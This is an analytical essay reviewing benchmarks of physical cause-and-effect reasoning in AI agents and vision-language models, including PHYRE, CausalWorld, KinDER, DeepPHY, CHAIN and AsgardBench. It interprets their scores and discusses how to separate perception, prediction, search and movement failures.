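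The *OmniEAR* project page reports that the tested models completed 85% to 96% of direct commands but only 56% to 85% of tasks that required reasoning about tools. The same models took both kinds of test, so an inability to issue valid commands can't fully explain the lower scores. The tool tasks may also require more steps, which would lower success even if the reasoning were equally good.

OmniEAR describes scenes in text, which removes most of the perceptual difficulty. If the description gives a cabinet's weight, the agent doesn't have to try lifting the cabinet to discover it. OmniEAR therefore tests whether a model can use physical facts it is given, but provides little evidence about whether the model would find them in a real room.

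### Knowing and doing

A model may explain a task correctly and still do it badly. In the ToyBlocks tests, the model that controlled the arm often failed even with a correct plan, so a vision-language model could plan correctly without improving the arm's grip.

A model can also complete a task whose outcome it can't predict. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the catapult puzzles, but only when it could run trials first. A quiz would have shown only that it couldn't predict the throw. An agent that can try again may need only a rough idea of which way to adjust.

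Lu and colleagues did not have a robot carry out any of the plans, so Causal Planner's higher score is not yet evidence of better action. Comparing its average with a robot's average on another benchmark wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and completes 70% of tasks. The share of cases in which it does both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%:

0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4

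Suppose a model answers the causal question correctly in 70% of cases and completes the physical task in 70%. If it does both in 70% of cases, it succeeds at the task in exactly the cases where it answers correctly. If it does both in 49%, its answers and actions are unrelated, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Only a test that records both the answer and the action for each case can distinguish these two possibilities.

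The tester could let a robot lift each block, ask it whether a gentle push will move the block, and separately have it choose between a gentle push and a hard one. The question and the choice should come in different sessions, because answering first might prompt the robot to consider weight when it otherwise wouldn't. If the robot correctly predicts that a gentle push will fail but still chooses one, it has the relevant knowledge and doesn't use it to act. The tester could also record the choice of push separately from whether the block moves, so that clumsy movement isn't mistaken for a bad decision.

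## Can agents complete tasks that turn on physical cause and effect?

Tests built from whole tasks show more directly than a quiz whether an agent can use what it knows, but their scores are harder to interpret because a success rate does not distinguish between causes of failure. If a robot fails to move a heavy block, for example, it may not have known that a gentle push would be too weak. Or it may have mistaken the block for a light one, missed it with its finger, or run out of time before it considered a harder push.

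### One ball, and then physics takes over

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) reduced the task to a single decision. The player sees a two-dimensional scene of balls, bars and jars, with a goal such as making a green ball touch a blue wall. The player adds one ball of any size, or two in a harder version, and the simulator then runs without further input. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the player can try again, up to 100 times. The player has no arm to control, and colours mark the objects that have to touch, so there are no instructions to read.

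Each version has 25 puzzle templates with 100 variations of each. An agent can face new variations of templates it has practised, or templates it has never seen. The score rewards early success:

score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = log(k + 1) − log k

Here sₖ is the percentage of puzzles solved within k attempts, and k runs from 1 to 100. An agent that solved every puzzle on its second attempt would score 85, and one that always needed eleven attempts would score 48.

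The best agent was a neural network that rated 10,000 possible placements for each scene and tried the highest-rated ones first:

| Agent | One ball, familiar templates | One ball, new templates | Two balls, familiar templates | Two balls, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placements | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Trained network | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| Network that kept learning during the test | – | 56.2 | – | 39.6 |

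Gravity and collisions work the same way in every template, so the drop on new templates suggests that the network had learned more about which placements suit which scenes than about how balls move. It was trained only to predict success or failure. The network in the last row learned from up to 100 attempts at each earlier test puzzle, so the new templates gradually became familiar and its result is not a pure measure of transfer. None of the agents used what they saw during a failed attempt, such as the ball rolling just past its target.

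Bakhtin and colleagues report no human scores, but in 2020 Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum compared people with a program in a similar puzzle game, Virtual Tools, in which the player chooses an object and places it in the scene. People solved a wide range of puzzles in a handful of attempts. The program performed similarly by proposing a placement, simulating the result and adjusting its next proposal after each failure. It was given a physics simulator from the start, so its success shows how useful a causal model is when combined with a sensible search, but not that a machine can learn one. Bakhtin and colleagues discouraged entrants from using PHYRE's simulator inside an agent for this reason.

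*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) lists nine later papers with more advanced methods for PHYRE and notes that the two-ball version received little attention. Newer tests still use the format, including Interphyre, which has catapult puzzles.

### Changing one property at a time

PHYRE's templates differ in many ways at once, so a low score on new ones doesn't show which difference caused the trouble. Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *CausalWorld*, let researchers set each property separately. A simulated robot with three fingers builds shapes from blocks, and its score is the fraction of the goal shape that the blocks fill. Researchers can intervene on the goal, the blocks, the floor, gravity and even the masses of the robot's own fingers. Most variables have two ranges that meet but don't overlap:

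| Variable | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass | 15–45 g | 45–100 g |
| Block width | 5.5–7.5 cm | 7.5–9.5 cm |
| Floor friction | 0.3–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Gravity | 7–10 m/s² | 4–7 m/s² |

An agent trains with variables such as friction set within one range of values, A. At the start of every test episode, a protocol draws new values for one or a few chosen variables and leaves the rest at their defaults. Each agent goes through twelve protocols of 200 episodes each. If its score falls only when friction values come from a different range, B, the change in friction caused the drop.

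Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents with three standard reinforcement-learning methods. With enough practice, the agents learned to push, lift and place a single block, but none learned to stack two. Their scores on the stacking task stayed below one half because they only pushed the lower block into position.

Agents that had practised pushing a block to one fixed goal could handle new starting positions for the block but not new goal positions. They had never needed to take the goal into account, and agents that practised with varied goals didn't have the problem. Pushing works the same way whatever the goal, so the failure didn't come from ignorance of physics.

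When every variable changed during training, the agents learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the agents may have needed more data, or that no single strategy works for all the values. The agents weren't told the values, so they would have had to find them by acting and then remember them, like the robot that has to lift a block and remember its weight.

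An agent could also score well on the mass protocol without accounting for mass. In one of CausalWorld's control modes, the agent chooses where the fingers should go and the motors supply the force. A heavier block may then slide much as before, even if the agent ignores its weight. The protocol tests knowledge of mass only in tasks where a change of mass requires a different action.

Later papers used the same tasks with different training. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the twelve protocols to evaluate an agent that learns a representation of the causal factors, with an approach adapted from a method for counterfactual physics. The agent received the state of the scene as numbers, so the tests did not involve vision. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) studied how interventions and a gradual introduction to the environment affect what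 an agent can carry over to a new task.

### Thirteen methods on the same tasks

CausalWorld's first experiments compared only agents that learn by trial and error. Huang and colleagues compared planners, language models, imitation and reinforcement learning on the same physical tasks. KinDER has 25 simulated environments built around five challenges:

- understanding where objects are in relation to each other;
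- moving several objects without grasping them, for example by sweeping;
- using tools;
- fitting objects and movements into tight spaces;
- handling motion and forces, as in tossing an object over a barrier.

The researchers tested 13 methods in eight of the environments, with 250 trials of each method in each. The table shows average success over all eight, and success in three of them:

| Method | Has ready-made skills? | Average | Pack a shelf | Get past an obstacle | Pull with a hook |
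|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel planning | Yes | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 with worked examples | Yes | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 without examples | Yes | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Model predictive control, true simulator | No | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Vision-language-action model (π₀.₅), fine-tuned | No | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Diffusion policy, trained on demonstrations | No | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
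| Model predictive control, learned model | No | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The averages don't rank the methods by how well they reason, because bilevel planning starts with skills that people have already written. Each skill is a program that carries out an action, such as picking up an object with a chosen grasp. Bilevel planning searches over symbolic steps and then over movements, but it only has to choose and adjust these skills. The vision-language-action model has to produce every small movement itself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this difference in engineering effort, but the scores don't include it.

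GPT-5.2 had the same skills as the bilevel planner, so those two are easier to compare. Worked examples raised GPT-5.2's success at packing a shelf from 0.00 to 0.55. The examples probably showed it how to use the skills rather than teaching it that objects need space. If so, its original score of zero is weak evidence about its knowledge of cause and effect. Adding images did not change its average, since it already received the position of every object as numbers.

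Skills also restrict what an agent can do. In the obstacle task, the robot has to put an object on a spot that an obstacle may be blocking. It can sometimes shove the obstacle aside while holding the object, which is quicker than putting the object down to clear the spot first. Methods that control each movement directly can discover this shortcut, and three of them did much better than the bilevel planner.

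The most surprising result is on the hook task, in which the robot has to use a hook to pull a target out from among five obstacles. The vision-language-action model succeeded 43% of the time, and no other method exceeded 1%. The diffusion policy learned from the same demonstrations and never succeeded, so the demonstrations alone weren't enough. Pretraining on other robot data is a plausible explanation for the vision-language-action model's success, although the task's flat, simplified scenes look nothing like that data.

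The model had been given demonstrations of the hook in use and may have reproduced the movement, so this doesn't establish that it has learned why a hook works. A fairer test would offer two hooks, one too short or facing the wrong way, and record which the robot picks up.

The same model failed completely at sweeping objects into a drawer. It opened the drawer in only 1% of trials, so the task almost never tested whether it understood sweeping. The diffusion policy opened the drawer in 87% of trials and picked up the sweeping tool in 74%, but swept in all the objects in only 14%, so its main difficulty came after it picked up the tool.

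### When a perfect model isn't enough

KinDER also compared two methods that used the same planner and the same reward but predicted the results of actions differently. One used the true simulator and had an average success rate of 0.32. The other used a network trained on demonstrations and averaged 0.08. Because the planner and reward were the same, the gap comes from the network's wrong predictions.

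Much of that error came from predicting the robot's own movement rather than the behavior of objects. In the simplest task, the robot only has to move to a marked area with nothing in its way. Success was 0.92 with the simulator and 0.16 with the network, so the network hadn't reliably learned even how the robot's movements change its position. This may be because demonstrations show a narrow range of actions, while a planner tries many others.

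The planner with the true simulator could compute the exact effect of every action, yet it never succeeded in four of the eight environments. The failure was in search rather than causal knowledge, because the planner received no signal of progress until it reached the goal, and sampling movements at random almost never produces a long sequence that picks up a hook, moves it behind the target and pulls. A better learned model would therefore not have raised the score in those four environments.

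Bilevel planning never succeeded at the button task with ten buttons, for a similar reason. It had the right rules but too many plans to check, and its planning time rose from 1.5 seconds with one button to 38 seconds with ten.

KinDER excludes randomness and hidden information, so a robot never has to find out how heavy an object is before using it. High scores would therefore not show that a method can handle hidden properties.

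### Vision-language models in physics games

*DeepPHY*, a benchmark published in 2026 by Xu, Bu and colleagues, tested 17 vision-language models in six simulated games. The models chose from simplified actions. In PHYRE, for example, they picked one of 25 squares and one of five ball sizes. Most of the other games labelled the objects a model could act on, to make the visual part of the task easier.

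| Game | Best model | Random play | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE, within 10 attempts | 23.1% | 7.6% | – |
| I-PHYRE (remove blocks at the right moments), within 10 attempts | 81.7% | 62.5% | – |
| Angry Birds | 41.2% | 17.6% | 64.7% |
| Cut the Rope | 26.1% | 11.4% | 41.4% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier and have stronger successors. GPT-6 Astra scored 92% on Interphyre's catapult puzzles, where it could run trials first, which suggests that newer models are much better at puzzles of this kind. The older models' errors still show how a game score can mislead.

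In a simulated game of pool, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 100% of its attempts, the same as the human player, but even random play succeeded 48% of the time. GPT-4o-mini hit the target ball as hard as possible along the most direct line to a pocket. The simulation had no randomness, so a shot that worked once always worked. The models rarely used spin to control where the white ball would stop, which a player needs to do to plan the next shot.

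Scores can also understate what a model knows. On I-PHYRE, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25.8% of puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 20.5% for random play. After ten attempts, it had solved 58.3%, compared with 62.5% for random play. The model gained less from further attempts, probably because it kept trying similar ideas. Bakhtin and colleagues saw the same lack of variety in their network's choices and suggested that agents should deliberately vary their attempts.

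Before the models acted, Xu and colleagues also asked them to predict what would happen. This raised Claude Opus 4's score on PHYRE from 7.2% to 13.3% but lowered its score on I-PHYRE from 71.7% to 51.3%. Some models described the right outcome and then chose an action that didn't produce it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models can describe physics but can't use it to control events.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. If the goal is for a green ball to touch a blue one, a model can write that the green ball will roll into the blue one just by repeating the goal, without predicting anything. A stricter test would give the model an action that fails and ask where the green ball ends up.

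The simplified actions may also leave some puzzles with no solution among the 125 choices. PHYRE checks that each puzzle has a solution that still works if the ball shifts by half a pixel, but a square in DeepPHY's grid is about 51 pixels wide. If some puzzles are unsolvable, even an agent with perfect foresight would score below 100%. An agent's score is therefore better compared with that of random play using the same choices than with a perfect score.

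### Locks that hold themselves together

In *From Perception to Action*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) also remove the difficulty of movement. Their benchmark, CHAIN, has 32 puzzles made of interlocking pieces, such as traditional Chinese wooden locks, and 77 in which blocks must fill a container exactly. The model names a piece by its colour and chooses a move, and the simulator carries it out. The limit of 30 to 60 steps is well above what any solution needs.

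GPT-5.2 had the best overall score, 22.9%. It solved 24 packing puzzles but only one lock, and no other model solved more than one lock. Two human experts had solved every candidate puzzle, taking less than five minutes on average for those in the easy group. The tests date from February 2026, and newer versions of GPT have come out since.

Opening the locks depends heavily on cause and effect, because a piece can slide only if no other piece is blocking it. Wu and colleagues report that many models couldn't find the first piece to move, even with a picture of part of the internal structure, and tried pieces almost at random. One model, Kimi K2.5, opened no more locks when it was run four times on each puzzle instead of once, so bad luck doesn't explain the failures.

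The models may have lacked the necessary causal knowledge, misread the images, or had that knowledge but been unable to apply it through a dozen pieces. They may also have lost track of which pieces they had already tried, because each model saw only its last five turns. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model a written list of which piece blocks which. If it then opened the lock, its difficulty would lie in extracting the structure from the images, not in reasoning about it.

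The packing puzzles mainly test geometry and planning ahead. An arrangement is correct if the blocks fill the container without gaps or overlaps. GPT-5.2 solved all the easy puzzles, 55% of the medium ones and 6% of the hard ones. Lan, Song and colleagues describe on the *CHAIN* project page how several valid placements can leave a space that none of the remaining blocks fits. A model can therefore predict the result of each move correctly and still fail the puzzle by choosing moves in the wrong order.

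Wu and colleagues also asked models for a complete solution in one go. GPT-5.2's success rate on the packing puzzles fell from 31.2% to 9.1%. They attribute the drop to the lack of feedback, but the one-shot version also showed only one view of the scene, while the interactive version showed several, so part of the drop may have come from blocks the model couldn't see properly.

In a further test, none of five video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, produced a physically possible video of a wooden lock being taken apart, even when the lock had only two beams. Some showed a beam passing straight through the piece that held it in place.

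### A dirty mug and a full sink

Household tasks allow a sharper separation, because researchers can state the rules of cause and effect in advance. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models revise a plan when the scene isn't what they expected. A model asked to drink coffee from a mug, wash it and put it away may find the mug already dirty or the sink full. At each turn the model writes a complete plan, the simulator carries out only the first step, and the model gets new images and a note of whether the step worked.

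The simulator handles walking, reaching and grasping. The prompt also includes rules, such as the rule that an item must be in the sink before the agent can clean it. A model that fails has therefore usually failed despite being given the relevant rule.

| Model | Success with images | Success without images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3% | 25.0% |
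| Kimi K2.5 | 68.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 4.2% |

Without images, a model can still follow a standard routine for the task, and this was enough for the two best models in about a third of cases. Their other successes depended on seeing something and acting on it. The order of the top three models means little, because a gap of five percentage points is only about five of the 108 tasks, and GPT-5.2 was run only once.

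One variation isolates perception particularly well. The simulator shows a held object floating at the bottom of the image, so a held mug can look as if it is standing on a table. Tupini and colleagues normally add a translucent hand to show that the object is being held. When they removed the hand, GLM-4.6V's success rate fell from 30.6% to 15.7% and Kimi's from 68.8% to 61.4%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. The tasks and their rules were the same, so the drops came from misreading the image.

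Error messages had a more mixed effect. When the simulator explained why a step had failed, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 23.4% to 41.2%. The paper states that detailed messages helped every model, but its results show Kimi's score falling slightly, from 68.8% to 66.4%. A message such as "the mug must be in the sink" repeats a rule and also reveals that the mug isn't there, so an improvement doesn't show whether the model had missed the rule or the mug's position.

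Microsoft's *AsgardBench*, a summary of the same work, lists other recurring errors. Models got stuck repeating the same actions, confused clean objects with dirty ones and lost track of their progress, all of which an agent can do even if it knows every rule.

### Which failures come from missing causal knowledge?

The most reliable way to find the cause of a failure is to supply one part of the task correctly and see how much the score rises. Suppose a robot recognises the situation correctly 80% of the time, predicts the effect of its action correctly 50% of the time and carries the action out properly 60% of the time. If it needs all three and the errors are independent, it succeeds in

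0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24% of trials

Giving it the true state of the scene would raise this to 30%, a better controller to 40%, and correct predictions to 48%. Correct predictions would help most, so causal knowledge is the weakest part.

This method can miss a weakness in one part if another part fails completely. If the robot's search never finds a workable plan, correct predictions won't improve its performance, so its causal knowledge will look adequate without having really been tested. This happened in the four KinDER environments where the planner failed even with a perfect simulator.

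The benchmarks supply different parts, which determines what a failure can mean:

| Test | Finding the objects | Carrying out movements | Rules of cause and effect | Likely sources of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE with the trained network | Partly supplied, by colour | Supplied | Agent must learn them | Prediction, search |
| CausalWorld with numerical input | Supplied | Agent's job | Agent must learn them | Prediction, movement, exploration |
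| KinDER with the true simulator | Supplied | Agent's job | Supplied exactly | Search |
| CHAIN | Partly supplied, by colour | Supplied | Agent must work them out | Perception, prediction, memory, search |
| AsgardBench | Agent's job | Supplied | Supplied in words | Perception, keeping track |

By this standard, the clearest case of missing causal knowledge is KinDER's learned model, since replacing its predictions with correct ones quadrupled the average score. PHYRE's network is a weaker case. It did badly on new templates even though the physics was the same, but new templates also require new kinds of solutions, and nobody tested whether the network could find them when given correct predictions. The wooden locks are the most promising test for the same gap in vision-language models, because the simulator carries out the moves and the solution depends on which parts block which. But until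 researchers describe that structure to the models in words, failure to open a lock could equally be due to poor perception or poor reasoning.
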